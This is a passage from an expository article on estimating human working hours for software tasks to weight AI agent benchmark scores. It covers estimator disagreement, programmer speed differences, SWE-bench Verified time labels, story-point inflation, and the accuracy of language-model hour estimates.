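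Estimates for whole projects vary similarly. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a 1990 experiment in which 14 project leaders estimated the same project at 28 person-months on average, with a standard deviation of 18. Bids can vary even more. *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation* describes a tender in which 35 companies bid on one specification and the highest bid was almost 30 times the lowest. The companies with the least relevant experience tended to bid lowest. A bid also reflects how badly a company wants the contract, so the factor of 30 overstates the disagreement about hours, but a newcomer may bid low simply because it doesn't know what the work involves.

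Estimators mostly can't explain their figures, which makes disagreements of this size harder to resolve. Jørgensen recorded seven teams at a large consultancy as they estimated two projects each, and classified the reasoning behind more than 500 figures. In about 80% of cases nobody gave any reasoning. Half of these were bare numbers, and in the other half the team members negotiated up or down by feel until both sides could accept the result. Only about 5% used a simple rule, such as a fixed number of hours per type of screen, and another 5% compared the work with an earlier project. When he asked the estimators of 52 other projects to write down how they had reached their figures, about 60% described no method for getting from understanding the work to naming a number.

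An evaluator who asks for a written justification with each estimate will get a good account of what the ticket involves but a weak account of why it should take 6 hours instead of 12. The account of the ticket is still useful because it shows whether two estimators imagined the same work.

### Group estimates and planning poker

Teams usually handle disagreements over estimates by discussing them. In one experiment, 20 software professionals estimated the effort for a real project alone, then formed five groups of four that each agreed on an estimate. The groups' estimates were less optimistic than the individuals' and closer to the actual effort than the average individual's. This may be because four people together think of more of the activities a project needs.

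*Planning poker* is a structured way for a group to agree on an estimate, mostly in story points. Everyone reads the ticket and privately picks a numbered card, then the players reveal their cards together. Those with the highest and lowest numbers explain their choices, and the group plays again until it agrees. Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen, in *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, introduced the method for half the tasks of a real software project. For those tasks, the group's estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than a mechanical combination of the same people's individual estimates. Single experts estimated the other half, and their estimates were about as accurate as the group's. The experiment therefore supports discussion over mechanically combining individual estimates, but not over an estimate from one competent person who knows the system.

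Discussion could also make estimates worse. Moløkken-Østvold notes in *Combining Software Estimates* that research in other fields commonly finds that group discussion increases people's existing biases. Discussion can add information, as when one member remembers a database migration that the others forgot, but it can also add pressure, as when nobody wants to be the only person who thinks a seemingly easy ticket will take three days. The software results suggest that information had the larger effect in those cases, but they come from a small number of teams.

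Discussion always narrows the spread when a group has to settle on one figure, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. One project leader in Jørgensen's recordings asked the developer to go first because "If I say what I think, you will only think the same." The developer suggested three or four days, and the leader then said he had 40 hours in mind. For the next job the developer again went first, with 60 hours, and the leader said he thought so too. He may have reached 60 on his own, but nobody listening could tell. An evaluator gets five pieces of evidence when five engineers read a ticket separately and each write down 8 hours, but little more than one when the first engineer says 8 hours aloud and the other four agree, because the first number anchors the others' estimates.

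Independent estimates also preserve disagreement, which is useful. If two people play cards of 2 and 20 for the same ticket, they have probably understood it differently. In a task suite, that is a reason to rewrite the description or time the work. This warning is lost if the team records only the agreed figure, so evaluators who use planning poker should keep the cards from the first round, before anyone has spoken. They can still use the discussion to correct misunderstandings and collect a second, better-informed figure.

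### How much engineers differ in speed

Even if estimators agreed perfectly, engineers would still take different amounts of time on the same task. The most famous figure for this difference, 28 to 1, comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, by Sackman, Erikson and Grant. The study, done in the 1960s, was meant to compare debugging at a live terminal with debugging in batches, where programmers wait for each result. On one task, the slowest of the 12 experienced programmers took 170 hours and the fastest took 6. The differences between programmers were so large that they overshadowed the comparison between debugging methods.

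Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed the raw data and found that the 28 to 1 ratio compares people who worked under different conditions. Among programmers who used the same method of access, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the 12 had ignored the recommended high-level language and written in assembly, which is much slower to work in, and two of those three had the longest times. Without them, the ratio is 9.5 to 1.

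Prechelt also objected to comparing the best with the worst at all, because the ratio grows with the number of people, as a larger group is more likely to include someone slower. He preferred to divide the median time of the slower half of a group by the median time of the faster half. He applied this to a collection of experiments with 614 people, mostly students, and 61 tasks. The slower half usually took less than twice as long as the faster half, although the gaps were larger for writing programs from scratch. The slowest quarter typically took 2 to 3 times as long as the fastest quarter. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister's 1984 field study of 166 professionals from 35 organizations found a ratio of 1.9 between the halves.

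If times are lognormal, a ratio of 2 between the halves corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the log scale, or a factor of 1.7. That is not much smaller than the scatter between different consultants' guesses. However, the average of repeated timings converges on the real average, while the average of repeated guesses may converge on a figure that is too low.

The spread can be wider for programming tasks. Greg Wilson's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) describes a dataset of Prechelt's in which many people wrote the same program. Those who used Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of about 17. The 75th percentile time was 2.55 times the 25th, and the 90th was 3.7 times the median. Wilson concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, but the 90th percentile of working times represents a slow programmer, so the 3.7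 ratio compares slow programmers with typical ones.

If one engineer is slower than another by the same factor on every task, weighting tasks by either engineer's times gives the same pass rate. Differences in speed matter more when they vary by task, as when an engineer is quick with databases but slow with user interfaces. METR's timed attempts, which are relevant to time horizons, show variation of this general kind.

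Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, who ran the tender with 35 bids, studied the differences between whole teams in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*. They hired four of the bidders to build the same small web system at the same time from the same 11-page specification. They deliberately picked companies whose prices were far apart, but tried to keep as much else constant as they could. Each team had a project manager and two developers with at least three years of relevant education and three of experience, and all four teams used Java and similar tools.

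The most expensive company charged 6.4 times as much as the cheapest. All four delivered late. Calendar time varied much less than price, from 65 days to more than 81, and had no clear relation to the schedule each company had agreed. Part of the cheapest company's lower price came from shifting work to the client, who spent 155 hours answering questions and testing and installing the system, compared with 85 to 108 hours for the other companies. Adding the client's time at 60 euros an hour reduced the ratio between the most and least expensive to 3.4.

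The four systems did the same job, but *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, by Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, reports that they ranged from 4,983 to 26,679 lines of Java. The researchers later hired six developers, who each carried out the same three maintenance tasks on two of the systems while a plug-in recorded how long they spent on each file. File size and the number of changes explained almost all of the variation in time that their model captured. The same ticket can therefore take more or less time depending on the codebase, and an estimator who sees only the title and description cannot account for this.

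Anda and colleagues reported that prices for Norwegian road projects of about the same size varied only about a third as much, relative to their average, as the software bids did.

### Whose hours should a weight represent?

Engineers take different amounts of time on the same ticket, so "the hours this ticket takes" is incomplete until the evaluator specifies who does the work and when it counts as finished. The most important details are whether the engineer already knows the codebase, whether they may use AI tools, and whether the work ends at a first working version or when a reviewer accepts the change for merging.

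The twenty-item suite from earlier shows how much can depend on these assumptions. Suppose its 1-hour, 4-hour and 20-hour estimates are for an expert in the codebase who works without AI and stops at a first working version. A newcomer might need an extra 3 hours per ticket to find the right part of the code. Getting a change through review might add an hour to each. AI tools might cut the time by half on the short tickets, by a quarter on the medium ones and not at all on the long ones. These adjustments are invented for illustration, but their direction is plausible.

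| Reference engineer | Short items | Medium items | Long items | Weighted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, no AI, first working version | 1 h | 4 h | 20 h | 39% |
| Newcomer, no AI, first working version | 4 h | 7 h | 23 h | 52% |
| Expert, no AI, merged after review | 2 h | 5 h | 21 h | 45% |
| Expert, with AI, first working version | 0.5 h | 3 h | 20 h | 33% |

The score ranges from 33% to 52%, even though the agent's behavior is identical in every row and every set of hours is exactly right. Adding a fixed number of hours to each ticket makes the weights more equal, which raises the score of an agent that does well on short tickets. The newcomer's extra 3 hours should count on each ticket only if a different newcomer takes each one. If one person works through the whole suite, most of that extra time falls on the first few tickets.

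Evaluators should choose whose hours to use as weights based on the claim they want to make. To claim that an agent could replace the work of a company's own team, they should use the hours of people who know the codebase. A company deciding whether to give an agent tickets it would otherwise send to a contractor should use something closer to a newcomer's hours.

The finishing point should match how the evaluator grades the agent. If the agent passes when its change satisfies automated tests, weighting the task by hours that include two rounds of review gives the agent credit for work nobody checked. A loose finishing point also distorts measured times. Everyone worked until the task was completely and correctly solved in only a few of the experiments Prechelt collected, so some of the fast times belong to people who stopped early. Times for review tasks differed unusually little between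 people, and he suggests this is partly because a reviewer can declare the review finished at almost any moment, so differences in ability show up as missed defects instead of extra hours.

Whether to allow AI has become the hardest of these choices. An evaluator who wants a fixed unit would ask for hours without AI, so that scores from 2024 and 2026 are comparable. But estimators mostly compare a job with earlier ones, and an engineer who has delegated much of the coding to an agent for the last year or two has to rely on older memories. The engineer also can't scale up the AI-assisted time by a standard factor, because the tools change the mix of work. They can remove most of the typing from one ticket, while another takes as long as before because the engineer spends the time checking a plausible but wrong fix. The developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster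 or slower.

Hours with AI are easier for estimators to judge, but the estimate for the same ticket shrinks as the tools improve. This makes the weights partly circular, because as AI gets better at a kind of ticket, engineers using it need less time and the ticket weighs less. An agent could therefore improve on short tickets and gain little in the weighted score. Hours without AI are still the better choice for comparing agents across years.

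The question put to estimators should include what the evaluator has decided about the engineer's familiarity with the repository, the tools allowed and what counts as finished. Estimators have much less room to make different unstated assumptions when asked "How long would an engineer who has worked in this repository for a year, without AI tools, need until a reviewer accepts the change?" than when asked "How long would this take?"

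### The SWE-bench Verified time buckets

A well-known attempt to attach human time to benchmark tasks shows several of these problems. SWE-bench is a set of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human reviewers had checked. It hired 93 developers experienced in Python to judge whether the descriptions were clear enough and the tests were fair in 1,699 of the original issues. Three developers reviewed each issue.

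The developers also estimated how long each issue would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase, someone between a newcomer and an expert. The estimates covered understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing the code, but not review. The developers chose one of four time ranges for each issue without solving it. The 500 issues in the final set were distributed as follows.

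| Estimated time | Issues | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 1% |

Ranges like these are quick to fill in and make clear that the estimates are rough, but they are awkward as weights because someone has to choose a number for each range. Taking 7.5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours gives a total of about 263 hours, and the 45 issues above one hour account for 41% of it even though they are only 9% of the issues. The open-ended range is the worst, because "over 4 hours" could mean 6 or 16. The three issues in that range carry 7% of the total weight at 6 hours each and 17% at 16 hours each.

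Little is publicly known about how well the annotators agreed on time, although anyone could work it out from the individual labels OpenAI released. If the annotators' estimates varied as much as those of the consultants in Grimstad and Jørgensen's experiment, one person answering twice would pick the same fourfold range about two-thirds of the time, and two different people would agree about half the time. The real rates are probably somewhat higher, because the lowest and highest ranges each have only one neighboring range and because the annotators could see the actual fix. However, seeing the fix also tends to make a problem look easier.

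By 2026, SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful for comparing the strongest models. In February, OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Such tests distort scores more when evaluators weight problems by hours, because a broken test on one long issue lowers the score as much as failing many short ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, marked the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page in September 2026.

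## Story points and their inflation

A team that uses story points gives each ticket a number such as 3 or 8 instead of an estimate in hours. An evaluator who builds a suite from that team's backlog can use the points as weights if every point stands for the same number of hours, because that number cancels out of the weighted pass rate like any other uniform bias. The weights become distorted when the hours per point vary with the size of the ticket, the team or the date.

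### How a team assigns points

Teams that use points usually work in *sprints*, fixed periods of two to four weeks. Before a sprint, the team compares each waiting ticket with a *reference story*, a ticket that everyone knows well and that the team has agreed to call, for example, 2 points. A ticket that looks like the same amount of work also gets 2 points, and one that looks half as big gets 1. Jørgensen, in *Relative estimation of software development effort*, lists this method among the ways people judge work by comparison, along with asking how much larger a project is than an earlier one.

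Most teams limit themselves to a few values. Mitrais, a software company, gives the scale as 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 40 and 100. From 1 to 13 these are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, so most steps up add about 60%. Teams often choose a value by planning poker, the simultaneous vote described earlier. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (Maha, Rahman and Roy, 2026) cites a figure of five to ten minutes per ticket, which for five people and a hundred tickets comes to roughly 40 to 80 hours of working time. An evaluator who uses existing points avoids that work.

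A team plans using its *velocity*, the number of points it completes in one sprint. *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (Choetkiertikul, Dam and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a team that finishes four tickets of 3 points each, for a velocity of 12. A team with a velocity of 20 points per two-week sprint would need about ten weeks for a 100-point release. This arithmetic works whether a point takes the team two hours or ten, as long as the team stays consistent for a few months. Teams therefore have little reason to define a point in hours or to notice if its meaning slowly changes.

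### What kind of scale points form

Weights have to be on a *ratio scale*, where 8 means eight times as much as 1. Many ratings, such as shirt sizes, are only *ordinal*, which means they put things in order without measuring how far apart they are. Story points are supposed to form a ratio scale. Choetkiertikul and colleagues write that a two-point ticket should take twice as much effort as a one-point ticket.

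*Agile Effort Estimation* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) lists five tickets from the open-source project Spring XD that concern the same messaging component. The team gave 1 point to a bug in which the software ignored a setting, 2 points each to two documentation tickets, 3 to making some defaults configurable, and 8 to dividing message traffic between machines in advance. The order is plausible, but the last ticket may not have taken eight times as long as the first, and most teams never check whether such ratios hold.

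Some teams have stopped estimating in numbers. Vetrò, Dürre and colleagues worked with a German company that replaced its points with a shorter, non-numerical scale (*Combining Data Analytics with Team Feedback to Improve the Estimation Process*). These labels can't be added up, so an evaluator would have to find out how many hours each one usually represents.

Rounding estimates to a few permitted values adds surprisingly little error. Jones, who analyzed the SiP tickets, calculated this error on The Shape of Code for an ideal estimator who knows the exact time of every task and rounds it to a whole number of points from 1 to 5. The average error is between 14% and 17%, depending on the distribution of task times, which is far less than the typical difference between two real estimators.

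Teams don't always keep to the permitted values. The Shape of Code's *Some information on story point estimates for 16 projects* (2024) shows that developers in all but one of the projects sometimes chose numbers outside the Fibonacci sequence, often a 4. In Data Management, the software project of an astronomy observatory, 28% of the values were not whole numbers. Choetkiertikul and colleagues removed tickets with zero points, such as bugs that nobody could reproduce, and an evaluator who keeps them gives those tickets no weight.

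The top of the scale matters more. The average Data Management ticket in their dataset has 9.57 points and the most common value is 1, but some tickets have 100. By the rule of thumb for weighted averages given earlier, the project's 4,667 tickets count as about 1,160 equally weighted ones. A 100 on a planning card often means little more than "too big to estimate", but as a weight it counts as much as a hundred one-point tickets.

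### Does an 8-point ticket take eight times as long?

*On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort in Agile Open-Source Software* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) is the largest test of story points against development time. It compares the points on 37,440 tickets from 37 open-source projects with the time developers took to complete them, using three correlation measures. Averaged across the three measures, the correlation was strong in 7% of projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%.

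Some of that weakness may come from how working time is measured. Open-source developers rarely log their hours, so researchers often estimate working time from the dates in the issue tracker. The time between those dates includes nights, weekends and waiting, which lowers the correlation even if the points are perfect. However, the researchers found similar results when they used actual development time, so measurement is probably not the whole explanation.

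They also checked whether development time was proportional to points within each project, and concluded that the estimators misjudged 78% of cases. But Jones puts the share of accurate hour estimates at about a third for tasks of a few hours, so most of those miss as well. He also had an unusual dataset from a team of three who estimated in points and recorded their actual hours. The shares of their estimates that fell within a factor of two and a factor of four were close to those for estimates made in hours.

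Points therefore seem about as noisy as hours, although a three-person team is weak evidence for that. Noise tends to average out over a large suite. A steady change in hours per point as tickets get larger would be more serious, because it would make the weights wrong in the same direction for every large ticket.

Published figures from Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, suggest such a pattern. In its customers' data, the median time from start to finish was about 4 days for 1-point tickets, 6 days for 2-point tickets and 8 days for 3-point tickets. Each extra point added 2 days to the 2 days that every ticket seemed to need regardless of size, so a 3-point ticket took only twice as long as a 1-point ticket. Times varied widely around these medians, and 1-point and 5-point tickets both commonly took anywhere from less than a day to more than three weeks.

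These are calendar days, and much of the fixed part may be time spent waiting for a reviewer. But every ticket also takes some fixed effort, such as finding the right file, running the tests and writing up the change. Suppose a ticket takes 2 hours plus 2 hours per point, and a suite has ten 1-point tickets and two 8-point tickets.

| Tickets | Points each | Hours each | Agent's success rate | Share of all points | Share of all hours |
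|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 90% | 38% | 53% |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 10% | 62% | 47% |

The agent's pass rate is 41% when weighted by points and 52% when weighted by hours. The points are poor weights even though they correlate perfectly with the hours.

Points for large tickets could also be too low, because people who compare two tasks tend to judge them as more alike than they are. An evaluator can't tell which effect is stronger in a particular team without some recorded hours.

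### Is one team's point worth the same as another's?

Choetkiertikul and colleagues collected 23,313 tickets with story points from 16 open-source projects. The most common value was 1 in six of the projects, 5 in another six, 3 in two and 8 in two. The projects' averages vary even more, as this selection shows.

| Project | Tickets | Mean points | Median points | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
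| DuraCloud | 666 | 2.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Talend ESB | 868 | 2.16 | 2 | 1 |
| Mesos | 1,680 | 3.09 | 3 | 3 |
| Talend Data Quality | 1,381 | 5.92 | 5 | 8 |
| Aptana Studio | 829 | 8.02 | 8 | 8 |
| Data Management | 4,667 | 9.57 | 4 | 1 |
| Moodle | 1,166 | 15.54 | 8 | 5 |

If an evaluator pooled equal numbers of tickets from DuraCloud and Moodle and weighted them by story points, the Moodle tickets would carry about 88% of the total weight. Moodle's tickets might be seven times as large, or its developers might use bigger numbers, and the points alone don't show which. Even the two Talend projects, which belong to the same company, have average story points that differ by a factor of 2.7.

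(Anyone who takes weights from this dataset should use the raw values. Tawosi and colleagues found that the published code for the original model lowers the largest values in each project to a cap. In Data Management, this turned 319 training tickets with between 25 and 100 points into tickets with 21.)

Velocity isn't a common measure either. Scott, Charkie and Pfahl, in *Productivity, Turnover, and Team Stability of Agile Teams in Open-Source Software Projects*, found average velocities between 8 and 18 points per sprint in two projects and around 100 in the other five. One project reached 800 points in a single sprint. These figures depend not only on the size of a point but also on the number of developers, the length of the sprint and the share of tickets that got any points.

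Choetkiertikul and colleagues contrast story points with *function points*, an older measure of software size. People trained in the standard rules can count function points from a program's inputs and outputs, and should all get about the same total. Story points come from one team's shared experience and biases, so they may be useless for comparing teams.

Pooling tickets from teams that size their points differently can distort a score. Suppose two teams each contribute 300 hours of work. A point takes 6 hours in team A and 1.5 hours in team B, so team A's tickets total 50 points and team B's total 200. An agent that completes 60% of team A's work and 20% of team B's has completed 40% of the hours, but its pooled score is 28% because team B's work accounts for four-fifths of the points.

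Supporters of relative estimation argue that it removes differences between individuals, because a fast engineer and a slow one may disagree about the hours but agree that one ticket is twice the size of another. Jørgensen and Escott examined this idea in two experiments in *Relative estimates of software development effort* (2022). In one, they randomly assigned 102 professional developers to estimate the same tasks in either story points or work-hours, and the estimates in points were less accurate. In the other, they timed 20 professionals on the same five programming tasks to analyze how much the ratios between tasks vary from one developer to another.

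The ratios between tickets' story points can't be the same for everyone if engineers' relative speed varies by task. An engineer who is quick with databases and a colleague who is quick with interfaces will disagree about whether a database ticket or an interface ticket deserves more points, and each will be right about their own work.

Comparing tickets cancels a person's general tendency to estimate high or low, but that tendency accounted for only about a third of the variance among the consultants Grimstad and Jørgensen studied.

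### Points that change after planning

Teams sometimes revise a ticket's points after planning the sprint. Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera (2022), in *Story points changes in agile iterative development*, traced such revisions through the logs of 19,349 tickets in seven open-source projects. They counted only revisions made more than an hour after someone assigned the ticket to a sprint.

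On average, 10% of tickets had their points revised, with individual projects ranging from 3% to 17%. Most of these tickets changed only once. On average across the projects, 57% of the revisions were increases, and the median increase was between 58% and 100%, depending on the project. One refactoring ticket went from 1 point to 10 because the work was more complicated than the developer had expected. Decreases were also large. A ticket in Data Management fell from 10 points to 6 when the team dropped one of its subtasks.

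A revised estimate partly reflects what happened during the work. In five of the seven projects, the person doing the work made most of the changes, typically between 2 and 17 days after the ticket entered the sprint, and had often seen some of the difficulties by then. The refactoring ticket's original 1 was a forecast, but its revised 10 was partly based on what the work had turned out to involve.

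If an evaluator checks how well a team's points predict its hours, the leak from revised tickets makes the team look better at estimating than it was. If the evaluator gives a language model a ticket's points or change log and asks for an estimate in hours, the model gets a hint that would not exist for a new ticket. The weights in the suite are also inconsistent, because about a tenth of them include hindsight.

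Revising story points in hindsight can lower an agent's score considerably. In a suite of 20 tickets worth 60 points, with the refactoring ticket at its original value of 1, failing that ticket lowers the score by less than 2 percentage points. Revising the ticket to 10 points raises the total to 69, and the same failure then lowers the score by more than 14 percentage points. Tickets that surprise a human engineer probably tend to be hard for an agent too, so upward revisions are likely to lower its score.

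Pasuksmit and colleagues found that story points nobody had changed were a better guide to development time than revised points, even though revised points use more information. By one measure of accuracy, this held in all seven projects, for both the planned and final values of the revised points. The final value was a better guide than the planned value in four projects. Revised points probably do worse because the tickets that need revision are harder to predict, and one correction isn't enough to fix their estimates. The study measured development time from "in progress" to "done", so this measure has the same weakness as other tracker data.

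The issue tracker keeps the old story points, so evaluators can use either the planned or the final value. An agent that works from the original description should be scored with the planned points, and one that works from the final description with the final points. The odds that someone had rewritten a ticket's text during the sprint were between 2.25 and 4.35 times as high for tickets whose points changed as for those whose points did not, and the rewriting often widened or narrowed the job. Tickets whose scope changed a lot are better left out.

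### Inflation

*Story-point inflation* means that a team gives more points to the same amount of work over time. For example, a ticket that would have earned 2 points in January earns 3 in June. Hours per point fall and velocity rises, although the team does no more work than before.

The usual explanation is that someone has turned velocity into a target. Velocity is meant for planning, but it looks like a measure of output and people readily use it as one. Scott and colleagues, for example, use points completed per developer to approximate productivity. If a manager asks a team for more points per sprint, the easiest response is to choose the higher card whenever a ticket seems to fall between two. A team that always did this instead of choosing the nearer card would inflate its points by a factor of about 1.25, and one that moved every ticket up one card would inflate them by about 1.6,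 though no single estimate would look unreasonable in either case.

Inflation can also happen without any pressure. The engineers who chose the reference stories leave, and their replacements learn what a 3 looks like from last month's tickets instead of the original examples. The same process could also make a point stand for more work, which is the opposite of inflation. Pasuksmit and colleagues allowed for drift by including the year of the estimate in their statistical model, and illustrated it with a 2-point ticket that takes 2 hours in 2015 and 4 hours in 2022.

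Teams and agile coaches often describe inflation from experience, but measurements are hard to find, so the evidence on how common it is and how fast it usually happens is still anecdotal. Measuring it requires both points and hours from the same team over a long period, and public data of this kind are rare. When Jones wrote about the three-person team in 2023, he had not seen a dataset with both before.

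Upward revisions and rising velocity are both weak evidence of inflation. Teams revise story points up more often than down during a sprint, but with the typical sizes that Pasuksmit and colleagues report, these revisions would raise a project's total by at most about 4%. They also happen in every sprint, so they don't accumulate from one sprint to the next. Rising velocity has other possible causes. Scott and colleagues found that sprints with high velocity per developer tended to be those in which few people had joined or left.

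AI coding tools may be adding a new source of drift. In *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (The Shape of Code, 2026), Jones argues that estimates are tied to habits, such as a preference for round numbers (1, 2, 4 and 7 hours). He suspects that developers with AI tools will keep giving the same estimates and put more functionality into each task to fill the time. Teams that use points could carry on as before, but some treat one point as one hour, and he asks whether they too will make their tickets bigger. If they do, a point will stand for more functionality than it does now.

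This is a prediction, and Jones offers no data for it. But the alternatives are just as awkward for anyone who uses points as weights. A team that keeps comparing tickets with its old reference stories will spend fewer hours per point as the tools improve. A team that estimates in hours and keeps its tickets the same size will give them fewer points. Under either approach, an old 5 and an old 3 may no longer be in the right proportion, because the tools speed up some kinds of work much more than others.

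### Pooling two quarters

Suppose a team completes 600 hours of tickets in the spring and another 600 in the summer. In between, its manager starts reporting velocity to the board, and the number of points per hour of work rises by a factor of 1.5. An evaluator pools all the tickets into one suite. The agent does better on the spring tickets, perhaps because their solutions were already public when its developer collected the training data.

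| | Spring | Summer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Story points | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Hours per point | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Hours in completed tickets | 360 | 180 | 540 |
| Points in completed tickets | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Pass rate weighted by hours | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Pass rate weighted by points | 60% | 30% | 42% |

Inflation lowers the agent's pass rate by 3 percentage points here. Because the inflation is uniform within each quarter, the two pass rates agree for each quarter. The error comes only from giving the summer 60% of the weight instead of 50%. If the agent did equally well in both quarters, there would be no error. Even if it passed everything in the spring and nothing in the summer, the error would be only 10 points.

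Totals are much more sensitive to inflation. If an agent completed 300 hours of work in each quarter, its output would appear to rise by 50%, from 100 points to 150, even though it had not changed. Converting points to hours at the pooled rate also gives the wrong length for individual tickets. At 2.4 hours per point, an 8-point ticket is recorded as 19.2 hours in either quarter, but such a ticket took about 24 hours in the spring and 16 in the summer. These errors affect any plot of success against task length.

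### Hours per point

The repair is to work out the hours per point separately for each team and each period, using tickets for which someone recorded the hours. For one team in one quarter,

*k* = total recorded hours / total points on the same tickets

and the estimated hours of any other ticket from that team and quarter are *k* times its points. In the example, *k* is 3 for the spring and 2 for the summer. The agent's completed tickets then come to 120 × 3 + 90 × 2 = 540 hours out of 1,200, which gives the correct 45%. The same step fixes the comparison of teams A and B.

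The evaluator should divide total hours by total points instead of averaging each ticket's hours per point. If tickets of 1, 2 and 8 points took 4, 5 and 16 hours, the totals give 25 / 11, or 2.3 hours per point. Averaging the three ratios gives 2.8, which would overstate the 25 hours of work as 31.

A team that has never logged hours can estimate its hours per point by dividing the hours it was paid for by its velocity. This is cruder than using logged hours, because paid hours include meetings and support work, and a team with a lot of either will seem to have large points. A sprint is too short a period for this calculation, and a quarter is safer, because points are often counted in a different sprint from much of the work. Jones found that in Data Management about 14% of tickets passed through two sprints, 5% through three and 2% through four.

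Even with good records, *k* is less precise than it looks. If individual tickets scatter around the team's average with the log-scale noise of about 0.7 typical of hour estimates, a *k* from ten equally sized tickets has a standard error of about 25%. Comparing two such quarters gives an uncertainty of roughly 36%, which is too much to reliably distinguish inflation of 1.5 from chance. With fifty tickets in each quarter, the uncertainty falls to about 16%. Teams with a few very large tickets need more tickets, because the large ones dominate the totals. Splitting the data by team, quarter and ticket type soon leaves too few timed tickets per group, and the correction may then add more error than it removes.

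A single factor also can't correct a scale on which hours aren't proportional to points. In the suite where every ticket took 2 hours plus 2 hours per point, multiplying all the points by the same *k* leaves the score at 41% instead of 52%. With enough data, an evaluator can replace *k* with the average recorded hours for each point value. These averages will be least reliable for large tickets, which are the rarest and affect the score most.

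Whether to apply the repair depends on why the hours per point changed. The fall from 3 hours to 2 in the example was inflation, but a team that kept its points steady and began using AI tools could produce the same records. The summer's 300 points would then represent 900 hours of unaided work that the team did in 600. If the evaluator wants hours without AI, the agent has completed 360 of 600 hours in the spring and 270 of 900 in the summer, or 42% overall, the same as the score from plain points. Applying the repair would wrongly raise the score to 45%.

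An evaluator can't tell inflation from a faster team using recorded hours, but can do so by taking about thirty tickets from the earlier period, removing their points, and having the team estimate them again. If a 2 has become a 3, the points have inflated, and if the new values match the old ones, the team has become faster. At the level of inconsistency that Grimstad and Jørgensen found when the same person estimated twice, thirty tickets would measure the change to within about 11%, so inflation by a factor of 1.5 would be easy to see. The team must not remember the tickets well, because an engineer who lost a week to a migration will give it a higher number the second time even if the scale hasn't changed.

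## Hours estimated by language models

Evaluators increasingly want hour estimates for more work than people have time to read. In 2025, Anthropic wanted to know how long the work in 100,000 Claude conversations would have taken people without AI. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A company also can't show its customers' conversations to a panel of engineers, for privacy reasons. Anthropic instead had Claude estimate the hours from anonymized transcripts.

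A model can estimate hours for any number of items, but its estimates are hard to check. Most published checks compare them with people's guesses instead of recorded time.

### Predicting story points

Researchers were training models to estimate software tickets well before today's chatbots. Choetkiertikul and colleagues collected their story-point dataset to train Deep-SE, a neural network that predicted a ticket's story points from its title and description. In their 2016 tests, it consistently beat simple baselines, such as giving every ticket the project's average or median.

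Tawosi and colleagues repeated the work in 2022 with the original data and about 32,000 further tickets, and Deep-SE's advantage mostly disappeared. It beat the median by a statistically significant margin in only 8 of 42 comparisons. A model that can't beat the median is of little use for weighting, because giving every ticket the median estimate weights them all equally and produces the plain pass rate.

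Current work uses general-purpose language models. Maha and colleagues (2026) tested a method that retrieves similar past tickets and shows the model those tickets and their story points, much as a team compares a new ticket with its reference stories. The method beat older models in several comparisons, but not consistently.

Even a perfect model of this kind would only reproduce the story points the team would have chosen, including the team's inflation and its habit of picking 5 over 4. The evaluator would still have to convert the points to hours.

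### Tickets with logged hours

Anthropic's test on 1,000 open-source tickets is the exception, because it compared Claude's estimates with recorded time. The tickets came from JIRA, an issue tracker where developers can enter an estimate and later log the hours they spent. Claude's estimates correlated with the logged hours almost as well as the developers' estimates did by rank (0.44 against 0.50), but less well on a log scale (0.46 against 0.67). Claude saw only each ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the codebase and had seen how long similar tickets took.

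The developers' estimates account for 45% of the variance in the logarithms of the logged hours and Claude's for 21%, calculated by squaring the log-scale correlations. Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers', which is fair for the rank correlations but not for the log-scale ones.

The gap in log-scale correlation between Claude (0.46) and the developers (0.67) probably matters more for weights than the gap in rank correlation (0.44 against 0.50). If the logarithms followed bell curves, those log-scale correlations would correspond to rank correlations of 0.44 for Claude, which matches its result, and about 0.65 for the developers, well above theirs. The developers' advantage may therefore come largely from a minority of unusually long or short tickets whose size they recognized, and the long ones carry most of the weight in a suite.

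Anthropic also found that Claude's estimates were too high overall and much more compressed than the developers' (too high for short tickets and too low for long ones). Compression affects a weighted score even when the tickets are in the right order. Some of the compression may be regression to the mean, which also produces part of the size effect in human estimates. If an estimator had no real compression, the logarithms of its estimates would spread as widely as those of the logged hours. With Claude's correlation of 0.46, a ticket that took ten times as long would still get an estimate only 2.9 times as high on average, compared with 4.7 times at the developers' 0.67. Claude would therefore look more compressed than the developers just because its estimates are noisier.

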